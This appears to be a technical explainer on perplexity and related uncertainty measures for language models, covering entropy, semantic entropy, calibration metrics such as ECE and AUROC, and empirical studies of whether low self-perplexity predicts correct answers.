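# Perplexity as a measure of a language model's uncertainty about its own text, and as a training signal

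## What perplexity measures when a model scores its own text

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. The calculation uses the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word, and a low value means the text was close to what the model predicted. Speech recognition researchers at IBM introduced the measure in the 1970s, and it is still the usual way to grade a language model on text written by people. More recently, researchers have applied it to text the model wrote itself, and many of them read a low value as a sign that the model was sure of its answer. The calculation is the same for both kinds of text, but the result means something different.

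### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. If the program picked "all", the model might then give "the" a probability of 0.77.

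The chain rule of probability turns these separate predictions into a probability for a whole sequence:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In the example, the probability that the text continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. When a model answers a prompt, the prompt is always part of what is given, and the product includes only the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

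Such products shrink fast. Two hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability below one in a billion. Software therefore works with log-probabilities. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to a token or a sequence. It is zero for a certainty and becomes more negative as the token or sequence becomes less likely. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, but avoids the tiny numbers.

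Taking logarithms does not help with a second problem, which is that a long text gets a lower total than a short one simply because it has more tokens. Perplexity deals with this by averaging. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Suppose a model writes a three-token answer and gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The log-probabilities are about −0.105, −0.693 and −0.223, which average −0.341, so the perplexity is the exponential of 0.341, or about 1.41. The probabilities multiply to 0.36, and the cube root of 1/0.36 gives the same figure. The middle token contributes about two thirds of the summed log-probability, so one uncertain token can largely determine the perplexity of a short answer.

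A perplexity of k means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among k tokens. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of about 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". Three words are still possible at every step, but the perplexity is lower because the model gives red most of the probability and the text is mostly red.

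### Grading a model on text that people wrote

Jelinek and colleagues at IBM wanted to measure how hard a speech recognition task was. In 1977 they showed by counterexample that neither vocabulary size nor the number of words the grammar allowed at each point was a good measure. A large vocabulary adds little difficulty if context nearly always determines the next word. They argued that perplexity was a better measure of the equivalent number of choices.

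Perplexity then became a way to measure the models themselves. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) proposed that researchers use the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of printed English, to measure progress in language modelling. Their own model predicted each word from the previous two and needed 1.75 bits per character, a perplexity of about 3.4 per character. They hoped later models would steadily lower this figure.

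Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity fell from 962 for a model that used no context to 170 for one that used the previous word and 109 for one that used the previous two. All three were tested on the same text, so the differences come from the models.

The comparison is valid only if the models did not train on the test text, which would make their perplexity artificially low. The models should also divide text into tokens in the same way, since the average is per token. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a comparison of 19 language models on a standard set of Wikipedia text, found that differences in tokenization could shift perplexity by up to 21.6%. Perplexity also varies with the kind of text, and a higher value does not mean the writing is worse. In *Lexical and Statistical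 Analysis of Bangla Newspaper and Literature*, Bhattacharyya and Bhattacharya (2026) found higher perplexity for literature than for newspapers in both Bangla and English.

Perplexity had a known weakness even for its original purpose, speech recognition. *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006) described the correlation between perplexity and a speech recognizer's error rate as poor. It suggested that this was probably because perplexity measures how well a model predicts correct text, while a recognizer has to choose among several candidate texts, most of them wrong. Someone who wants to know whether a model's answer is right faces much the same problem.

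### Scoring text that the model wrote

Self-perplexity is the perplexity a model assigns to text it generated itself. Measuring it takes almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates the probabilities as it generates the text. The model stays fixed while the text varies, and self-perplexity is meant to measure the quality of the answer or the model's certainty about it.

Perplexity on human text tests a model's predictions against the words a writer chose, so giving the actual next word a low probability counts as a poor prediction. The model's own text provides no such outside standard, because the model generates and scores it with the same probabilities. A model that replies "Paris" to every question with probability 1 has a self-perplexity of 1, the best possible value. On a page of human writing, it would give almost every word a probability of zero, and its perplexity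 would be infinite.

Over a long stretch of human text, a model's average negative log-probability cannot fall below the unpredictability of the writing itself, and any excess measures the model's error. When the model scores its own text, the same distribution produces and scores it, so the error term is zero by construction and only the spread of the model's own predictions remains. Self-perplexity can still carry information about correctness, but only if the model's predictions tend to spread out where its answers tend to be wrong. The definition does not guarantee this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

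The way a program picks tokens also affects the result. Most programs have a temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each pick. In an example from *Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of the most likely token from 0.44 to 0.95. An answer consisting of only that token has a perplexity of about 2.3 under the original probabilities and about 1.05 under the sharpened ones, although the model's knowledge is the same. A reported self-perplexity therefore means little unless the researchers say which probabilities they used and how the program picked the tokens.

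### Entropy

Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens that ended up in the text. Entropy is how spread out the model's whole next-token distribution is, whichever token is then chosen:

H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The sum runs over every possible next token x. If the four continuations of "So long and thanks for" were the whole vocabulary, the entropy would be about 1.21, whichever token the program then picked. The negative log-probability depends on the pick, and is 0.82 for "all" and 2.53 for "that". An unlikely pick can therefore raise a text's perplexity even where the distribution was fairly narrow. Entropy over tokens also counts two wordings of the same answer as two possibilities, so a variant called semantic entropy measures spread over meanings instead.

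### Calibration and ranking

To test whether self-perplexity shows uncertainty, researchers turn it into a confidence score and compare the score with a record of which answers were right. A common conversion is to take the inverse. In the three-token example this is 1/1.41, or about 0.71, the geometric mean of the three probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe length-normalized probability of this kind as the natural extension of a classifier's confidence to generated text. (Dividing by length has side effects of its own.)

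Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration can only be measured over a large set of answers. It differs from accuracy, since a model that is right only 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is always 30%.

The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. An ECE of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every band. The result depends somewhat on where the researcher draws the bands.

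AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means every right answer scores above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A confidence score can do very well on AUROC and very badly on ECE, or the reverse. For example, a model might give two right answers with confidence 0.99 and 0.98, and two wrong ones with 0.96 and 0.95. Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 0.97 and only half the answers are right, so with all four in one band the ECE is 0.47. If all four scores were 0.5 instead, ECE would be zero, but AUROC would fall to 0.5 and the scores would no longer help find the mistakes.

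Something close to the first case occurs in practice. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested perplexity as a confidence score for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, on the hard factual questions in SimpleQA. AUROC was 0.74, which is useful but far from perfect, and the ECE was 0.85. On questions this hard, such a large average gap between confidence and accuracy is almost certainly overconfidence. The researchers counted refusals as zero confidence for AUROC but left them out of the ECE, so the two figures cover slightly different sets of answers, and some of the ranking ability may come from refusals. The result still suggests that the score might help a person decide which answers to check first, but that reading it as a probability of being right would be a serious mistake.

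### Post-training

The meaning of a model's probabilities also depends on its training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a large collection of human text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true next tokens more probable. This is designed to reduce the average negative log-probability per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so pretraining directly targets lower perplexity on human text.

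Post-training is everything that comes after this and turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. In instruction tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but in a collection of requests and good responses. In preference alignment, it learns from pairs of responses where a person or another model preferred one. The last stage uses reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer, such as those in mathematics.

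In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more probable. A base model's probability for a token estimates how often that token would come next in human writing, but after reinforcement learning, a token may be probable because it helped produce responses with high rewards. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training tends to make their calibration worse even when it improves accuracy.

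### Three claims about self-perplexity

Researchers have justified using self-perplexity with three different claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The most common claim is that a model's perplexity on its own text shows how uncertain the model is, and that answers with high perplexity are therefore more likely to be wrong. Experiments can test this with AUROC and ECE and compare the results with other signals, such as the confidence a model states when asked.

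The claim that text with low self-perplexity is better written or more useful needs a different test, since a dull sentence can be both true and highly predictable. The Bangla result is a reason for caution about this claim, although it concerns human text.

The boldest claim is that self-perplexity, or a related measure such as self-certainty, can guide training. A developer could reward a model for confident answers, or use perplexity to choose its training examples, without anyone checking whether the answers are right. Even a strong correlation between confidence and accuracy would not show that this works, because training changes the confidence itself. A model rewarded for low perplexity can become more accurate, or just more certain of the same mistakes.

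All of this research is limited by the fact that many companies do not let users see token probabilities. Tao and colleagues described these probabilities as typically unavailable for commercial models. In their comparison, they computed perplexity only for models whose internal numbers are public, and for closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 they had to work from the text the models produced. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the companies' published documentation for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

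## What the mathematics allows perplexity to say about uncertainty

When a program samples text from a model's own probabilities, the expected negative log-probability of that text equals the entropy of the model's distribution. Self-perplexity therefore reflects the spread of the model's predictions rather than their accuracy.

### The entropy identity

Take a single token first. The program picks token x with probability p(x), and that pick has a negative log-probability of −ln p(x). The expected value is each possible score multiplied by its probability, added up:

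E[−ln p(x)] = Σ p(x) × (−ln p(x)) = H

This is the formula for entropy. In the "So long and thanks for" example, the score therefore averages 1.21, the entropy of the four-word distribution, over many picks.

The chain rule extends the result to whole texts. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) gives the per-token version, in which the expected logarithm of perplexity for sampled texts of N tokens equals the entropy of the model's distribution over such texts, divided by N.

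They also proved that as a single sampled text gets longer, the logarithm of its perplexity converges to the average entropy of the next-token distributions the model produced along the way. The proof allows each token to depend on earlier ones in any way, but it requires every possible token's probability to stay above some tiny minimum. If every distribution looked like the four-word example, the score of a single token would typically differ from the entropy of 1.21 by about 0.53, and the average over 100 tokens would differ by about 0.05. The perplexity of a long response is therefore a good estimate of the model's average entropy, while the perplexity of a three-word answer depends heavily on which words happened to be sampled.

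Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) point out in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* that the probability a model assigns to a string is, strictly speaking, its estimate of how likely that text is to follow the prompt, based on the training data. An answer may be likely because it is true, because people often repeat it, or because its wording is conventional.

### Wording and meaning

Suppose a model can answer a question in four ways, each with a probability of 0.25, and all four state the same fact in different words. Each answer has a negative log-probability of 1.39, so the entropy is also 1.39. If the four answers instead name four different cities, these values don't change, and neither does the perplexity of each answer if all the answers have the same number of tokens. Yet the model gives the same fact every time in the first case, while at least three quarters of its answers are wrong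 in the second.

Semantic entropy is the usual remedy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed adding up the probabilities of all strings that share a meaning before calculating the entropy:

p(c) = Σ p(s), over all strings s with meaning c

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), over all meanings c

The four phrasings now have a semantic entropy of zero, while the four cities still have 1.39. Kuhn and colleagues use a less extreme example, in which a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The ordinary entropy is 0.94, and merging the two Paris answers reduces it to 0.33.

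A model can produce too many strings to list, so researchers estimate semantic entropy from a sample. They have the model answer the same question several times. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go in the same group if each follows from the other. The comparison includes the question, because "Paris" asserts nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". The researchers then add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy over the groups.

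Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping by hand on 300 generated answers and found it 92.7% accurate for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. They often needed fewer than 20 samples per question, but generating even five samples takes far more compute than calculating perplexity, which uses only the answer the model has already written.

Errors in grouping answers change the semantic entropy. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that splitting one belief into several groups makes the model look more uncertain than it is. Merging two different answers would have the opposite effect. Some newer variants group answers differently. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), for example, uses the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Unimportant words also still influence semantic entropy too much because it adds up string probabilities,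 as Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge.

### Averaging and summing

Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. For example, in a 20-token answer to a question about who did something, the model might give the name a probability of 0.05 and each of the other 19 tokens 0.99. A second answer might have only two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. The table compares these two answers with a long answer in which every token had a probability of 0.99.

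| Answer | Joint probability | Summed negative log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens: the name at 0.05, the rest at 0.99 | 0.04 | 3.19 | 1.17 |
| 2 tokens at 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| 317 tokens at 0.99 | 0.04 | 3.19 | 1.01 |

Perplexity makes the 20-token answer look much more certain than the two-token one, even though the model gave the name only a 5% chance. The sum reverses this order, but it also makes the 317-token answer look exactly as uncertain as the one with the improbable name.

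Whether that is a mistake depends on what the small doubts are about. If each of the 317 tokens carried a separate 1% risk of a factual error, the chance of an error-free answer would be about 4%. But if the model was only unsure whether to write "large" or "big", the total would mean very little. Kuhn and colleagues say that dividing by length assumes longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones, which they consider roughly valid in some settings. The assumption is less plausible when the expected answer is a word or two and the model writes a long sentence, since the extra length may itself be a sign of uncertainty. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found that answer length alone was a competitive predictor of errors on common question sets, so a sum may predict errors well on those sets partly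 because it grows with length.

One compromise is to use only the lowest token probability in the answer, which would be 0.05 for the doubtful name and 0.5 for the two-token answer. This flags the doubtful name, but it would also flag a correct answer with one unusual adjective. Another is to weight the tokens, as Lin and colleagues do. In one of their examples, a model answers a question about what Neil Armstrong did on a certain day in 1969, and its reply repeats the date and mentions Buzz Aldrin. The probabilities of those tokens have little to do with whether the answer is right, but an ordinary sum or average counts them as much as the words about landing on the Moon. Lin and colleagues prompt the model to check its answer, then give more weight to the tokens it attends to while checking. They choose which of the model's attention components to use by testing them on questions with known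 answers, so the method needs some outside information about correctness.

### The chosen token and its rivals

Since perplexity uses only the probabilities of the chosen tokens, it also does not measure how close the alternatives came. *Confidence, Not Perplexity* (Parupudi, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.4. The token contributes the same amount to perplexity whether the next most likely token had a probability of 0.39 or 0.1, although in the first case the two were almost equally likely.

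Parupudi describes the first case as high uncertainty and the second as high certainty, but the second label is questionable. If no other token has a probability above 0.1, the remaining 0.6 must be spread over at least six tokens, which gives an entropy of at least 1.75. In the first case, the entropy is only 1.06 if a single third token has the remaining 0.21. The second distribution is then more spread out overall, even though its top two probabilities are further apart.

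Parupudi's proposed replacement, the Confidence Score, multiplies the top token's probability by the standard deviation of the three highest probabilities. The score is about 0.035 in the first case and 0.057 in the second, so it rates the second as more confident, while entropy rates it as more uncertain. Measures based on the whole distribution recover information that perplexity discards. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) draws the same distinction between measures that respond to the shape of the distribution and those that use only the top probability. Choosing a measure still requires deciding whether one close alternative or many unlikely ones should count as more uncertain.

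### How the program picks tokens

The entropy identity holds only if the program picks tokens with the same probabilities it uses to score them. Many programs instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. In the "So long and thanks for" example, greedy decoding picks "all", with a negative log-probability of 0.82 (a perplexity of about 2.27), while ordinary sampling averages 1.21 (about 3.37). A low temperature has a similar but weaker effect, because it makes likely tokens more frequent.

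Parupudi had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answer 99 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.1. The low-temperature answer had the lower perplexity for every prompt. Parupudi presents this as evidence of a bias against creative text, but because the model and prompts were the same, it also shows how strongly temperature affects perplexity.

Other common methods discard the least likely tokens at each step and rescale the rest. Lin and colleagues accept that the original probabilities then differ from the ones used to generate the text, but argue that both rank the possible answers in the same order. This is true for a single token but can fail over several, because the amount of rescaling at each step depends on the tokens already chosen.

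### Ambiguity and ignorance

Even a perfect measure of spread would not explain why the model's answers vary. The model may not know the answer, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, or the question may have several good answers, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) also counts variation between equally good phrasings as aleatoric.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives two medical examples. A well-informed model would have low entropy when asked which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, because the answer is always insulin. It would have higher entropy when asked which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, because metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all reasonable answers.

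They write p* for the true distribution of answers and p for the model's distribution, with different wordings of an answer already merged, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

H(p*) is the entropy of the true answers and represents ambiguity. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and represents ignorance. It is zero only if the two distributions match.

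If a question has exactly one right answer, H(p*) is zero and ignorance is −ln p(right answer). High entropy is then a bad sign. If a model gives no answer a probability above 0.25, the right answer has at most 0.25, so the model's ignorance is at least 1.39. Low entropy guarantees less, because the favoured answer may be wrong. Tomov and colleagues proved that ignorance is still probably low when entropy is low, provided that the model does well on average and is often confident. This is a good reason to expect low entropy to go with correct answers, but it depends on the model's average performance on questions of that kind, which can't be inferred from the entropy of one answer.

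The guarantees disappear once a question can have several right answers. Any distribution a model gives over K possible answers might match the true distribution exactly, in which case the model's ignorance is zero. Or the only right answer might be the one the model gave the lowest probability, which is at most 1/K, so the ignorance is at least ln K. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, and so is anything calculated from them alone, including perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy.

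In one of their test questions, the model has to name a princess in the film *Frozen*. They estimated a true distribution of 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna, based on how often each name appears alongside the relevant facts in a large body of text. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an entropy of 0.63 and no ignorance. If it gave the same split on a question with one right answer, its ignorance would be 0.40 if the more probable answer was right and 1.11 if the other was.

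This is a demanding definition of knowledge. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, but by this definition it is extremely ignorant, because it gives Anna no probability. Tomov and colleagues report that existing scores perform close to randomly at estimating this divergence on ambiguous questions, but a score might still help to find answers that are plainly wrong. Still, their proof shows that variation on an ambiguous question is poor evidence of error.

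Extra information can help uncertainty scores predict errors. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines these scores with a separate signal of whether the question is ambiguous, and uses that signal either to adjust the score or to send the question to a specialized error predictor. Whether uncertainty counts as chance or missing knowledge can also depend on what information is available. People normally treat a coin toss as chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance. Similarly, a vague question may have one right answer once the user explains what they meant.

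### Firmly learned falsehoods

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Sydney", treated as a single token, a probability of 0.97. The perplexity of that answer is 1.03, close to the minimum of 1. Semantic entropy is also low, because most samples will be "Sydney" in one wording or another. The right answer, Canberra, has a probability of at most 0.03, so the model's ignorance (the negative log of the probability it gives the right answer) is at least 3.5 nats. A model could acquire such a belief by training on text that consistently repeats the mistake.

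Chen and colleagues argue that this is a basic flaw in the field. In their view, the main methods group a model's outputs or internal states and measure how consistent they are, which cannot show whether the consistent answer is true. They mostly criticize semantic entropy and similar methods, and they don't count perplexity as a grouping method. But they apply the objection about truth to any score without an outside check.

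The objection is right about individual answers, but these scores can still help predict correctness. If a model is rarely confident and wrong, its low-entropy answers will be mostly right. How often models are confidently wrong has to be measured, and it will differ between models and subjects.

A second model can sometimes help detect a confident mistake. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty by a single model's own score, and found that models disagreed significantly more on the wrong answers than on the right ones. Comparing models would presumably help less with falsehoods they had all learned from similar training data.

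### The case for a single greedy answer

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) gives the best theoretical defence of a score based on one answer. The score is the summed negative log-probability of the greedy answer, which the paper calls G-NLL. The paper argues against dividing this sum by length, as perplexity does, so its defence covers a closely related score but not perplexity itself.

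Aichberger and colleagues start from proper scoring rules. A scoring rule grades predicted probabilities against what happened, and it is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. They show that the choice of scoring rule determines a measure of uncertainty with two terms, one for the spread of the given model's own outputs and one for how far that model diverges from other models that might fit the training data.

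With the logarithmic scoring rule, the first term is entropy over all possible answers. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large model, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Aichberger and colleagues use the zero-one rule instead, which only checks whether the outcome was the most likely one. The first term then becomes

1 − p(y*)

where y* is the single most likely string. Ranking answers by −ln p(y*) gives the same order. This quantity also has a name in information theory, min-entropy, and it is never larger than ordinary entropy. Finding y* exactly would mean searching every possible string, so they approximate it by taking the most likely token at each step:

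G-NLL = −Σ ln (highest token probability at step t)

The practical advantage of −ln p(y*) is that one greedy answer can be enough to estimate it. Aichberger and colleagues simulated small artificial distributions, with 20 possible tokens and strings of four tokens, whose true values they could calculate. Greedy decoding usually gave an accurate estimate, while entropy estimates remained noisy even with several samples. In their tests on real models, G-NLL matched or beat several sampling-based scores at predicting errors.

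G-NLL deals with two of the problems above. It sums the tokens' negative log-probabilities instead of averaging them, so the doubtful name in the 20-token answer counts in full, and it specifies greedy decoding, so temperature no longer affects the result. It also gives a reason to ignore how probable the next most likely answer is. If the top answer has a probability of 0.4, a sampled answer will differ from it 60% of the time, whether the next most likely answer has a probability of 0.39 or 0.1. Someone who cares only about that chance does not need to know how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers.

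However, Aichberger and colleagues assume that a model of the given type could represent the true distribution. They also leave out the divergence term, because estimating it would mean considering every other plausible version of the model. They call the remaining term aleatoric, but it covers all of the model's own spread, including any that Tomov and colleagues would attribute to ignorance. G-NLL is still very low when the model has firmly learned something false.

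Greedy decoding may also miss the most likely string. Suppose a model gives the first token "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.4. The most likely continuation of "A" has probability 0.1, while one continuation of "B" has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "A" and produces a string of probability 0.06, although the best string starting with "B" has probability 0.36. G-NLL is then 2.81 instead of 1.02, so the model looks less certain than it is. Missing the most likely string can only raise G-NLL, because no other string has a higher probability.

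The choice of the zero-one rule is debatable. It is proper, but it gives the best possible score to any forecast that identifies the most likely outcome, however wrong the other probabilities are. It also treats every other string as a miss, even one with the same meaning. Four phrasings of one answer, each with probability 0.25, therefore have the same G-NLL as four different answers with probability 0.25 each. This matters more for full sentences than for one-word answers, because sentences can be reworded in many more ways. Aichberger and colleagues describe a version that uses the probability of the most likely meaning instead, but estimating it takes several samples, which removes the computational advantage.

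## Tests of whether low perplexity predicts correct answers

In most tests of self-perplexity, researchers have a model answer questions with known solutions and mark each answer right or wrong. They calculate a score such as perplexity for each answer and measure how well it separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Low perplexity usually predicts correct answers better than chance, but how much better depends heavily on the questions, the model and the length of the answers.

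### The standard experiment

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a typical setup. GPT-4o and a small Llama model from Meta answered the first 300 problems from each of two mathematics collections, GSM8K and MATH, and the first 200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The setup compared perplexity, calculated from one response per question, with self-consistency, the share of ten sampled responses that give the same final answer.

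Besides AUROC and ECE, the study used the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. The score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Other researchers measure how accuracy changes when a system withholds its least confident answers. They often summarize the result with the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR):

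PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

Each A is the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share withheld. If a model is right 60% of the time, withholding answers at random leaves accuracy at about 60%. With an ideal score, the system would withhold all the wrong answers first, so accuracy would reach 100% once it had withheld 40% of all answers. PRR is the real score's improvement over random withholding, as a share of the ideal score's improvement. It is 1 for an ideal score, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random.

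How answers are marked also affects the results. Aichberger and colleagues marked short answers both by word overlap with the reference answer and by asking a larger model to judge them. For the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1, G-NLL (the summed negative log-probability of the greedy answer) had an AUROC of 0.824 with word overlap and 0.726 with the judge. The answers and their G-NLL scores were the same in both cases, so AUROC figures from studies with different marking methods are not directly comparable.

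### Short factual answers

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports the AUROC of perplexity for small models on eight datasets. For two of the models, it was 0.67 and 0.75 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, and 0.72 and 0.74 on SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems. It was near chance on Natural Questions (0.50 and 0.55) and GSM8K (0.54 and 0.50). A user who had tested perplexity only on TriviaQA would have overestimated how well it works on GSM8K.

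Semantic entropy does better than perplexity on some question sets and worse on others. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two scores on six models. On Natural Questions, semantic entropy was better for every model, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81 against 0.70 to 0.76 for perplexity. On another question set, perplexity was better for every model, with 0.86 to 0.89 against 0.82 to 0.84. Perplexity also did far better on Natural Questions here than in the eight-dataset comparison, so results for a single dataset may not carry over to another model or setup.

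Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL on TriviaQA, SVAMP and Natural Questions with six models. They compared it with five entropy scores, including three versions of semantic entropy, each calculated from ten sampled answers. Averaged over the three datasets, G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer length and marking method. Many of its leads were small, but G-NLL also takes much less computation. It did significantly worse on TriviaQA when they calculated it from a randomly sampled answer instead of the greedy one.

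The main exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama model after instruction tuning, where at least one version of semantic entropy beat G-NLL in all three comparisons. This was the largest assistant-style model tested, so the result matters for anyone hoping to use G-NLL on a deployed assistant.

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 scores on five models, including GPT-4.1. On questions with one right answer, summed log-probability, perplexity and semantic entropy had PRRs between 0.55 and 0.59. Semantic density, which combines the probabilities of sampled answers with how similar their meanings are, did best, with a PRR of 0.64. A simple consistency score did slightly worse than perplexity, so repeated sampling did not always help.

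Some of the differences between scores may be noise. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two compressed models with about 3 billion parameters each on 200 TriviaQA questions. For the Llama model, a simple measure of word overlap between samples had the highest AUROC, 0.84, and semantic entropy had the lowest, 0.69. For the Qwen model, semantic entropy had the highest, 0.89. But the 95% confidence interval for semantic entropy on the Llama model was 0.50 to 0.86, so 200 questions were too few to establish which score was better.

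Scores from a larger model are not necessarily more useful. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.61 to 0.75 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.66 to 0.73 for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the same family. For Llama 4 Maverick, the lowest AUROC on any dataset was 0.54. These models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so the results may not hold for newer systems.

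### Longer answers

Probability scores generally predict correctness less well when the model answers in full sentences. With the larger model as judge, Aichberger and colleagues found that G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73 on short phrases but only 0.56 to 0.65 on sentences. The score closest to perplexity in their comparison, the average log perplexity of ten samples, had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 on sentences. Sentences contain more irrelevant words, and averaging over them can hide a low probability on the one token that matters.

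Summing avoids this problem but makes the score depend on length. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 scores on three older open models. One of their four tasks used responses in which people had marked every statement that the supplied document did not support. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses and 85% of the longest fifth contained such a statement. Token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the uncertainty scores for that model and task.

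Agnimo and colleagues then compared responses of similar length. Summed log-probability still worked for Mistral 7B, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 in each length group, but it was near or below chance for both Llama models. Any success it had with the Llama models on this task therefore probably came from length. Even so, summed log-probability was among the best scores on average across the four tasks, and they recommend it as a baseline that takes little compute. The best score for one task was a poor guide to the best for another. For the same model on different tasks, the average rank correlation between the two orderings of scores was only 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

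Researchers had noticed perplexity's weakness on long answers before these studies. In 2024, Ye and Ng cited earlier work that had found perplexity ineffective for deciding which generated answers to keep. The problem matters more with newer models, which often write out long reasoning before they answer.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before an answer of two or three tokens, so perplexity over the whole response mostly measures how predictable the working was. With 2,000 tokens of working and a three-token answer, the answer makes up about 0.15% of the tokens being averaged. Scoring only the answer tokens therefore seems natural.

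Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared a token probability score, which is the inverse of perplexity, with agreement, the share of 100 further responses that gave the same final answer. They tested both on nine reasoning models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Nemotron families, using 1,000 questions from each of two mathematics datasets and three sets of factual and science questions. Not every model could do every task, which left 36 combinations of model and dataset.

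| Score | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on mathematics | ECE on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, whole response | 0.655 | 0.222 | 0.197 | 0.102 | 0.293 |
| Token probability, final answer only | 0.622 | 0.297 | 0.296 | 0.147 | 0.445 |
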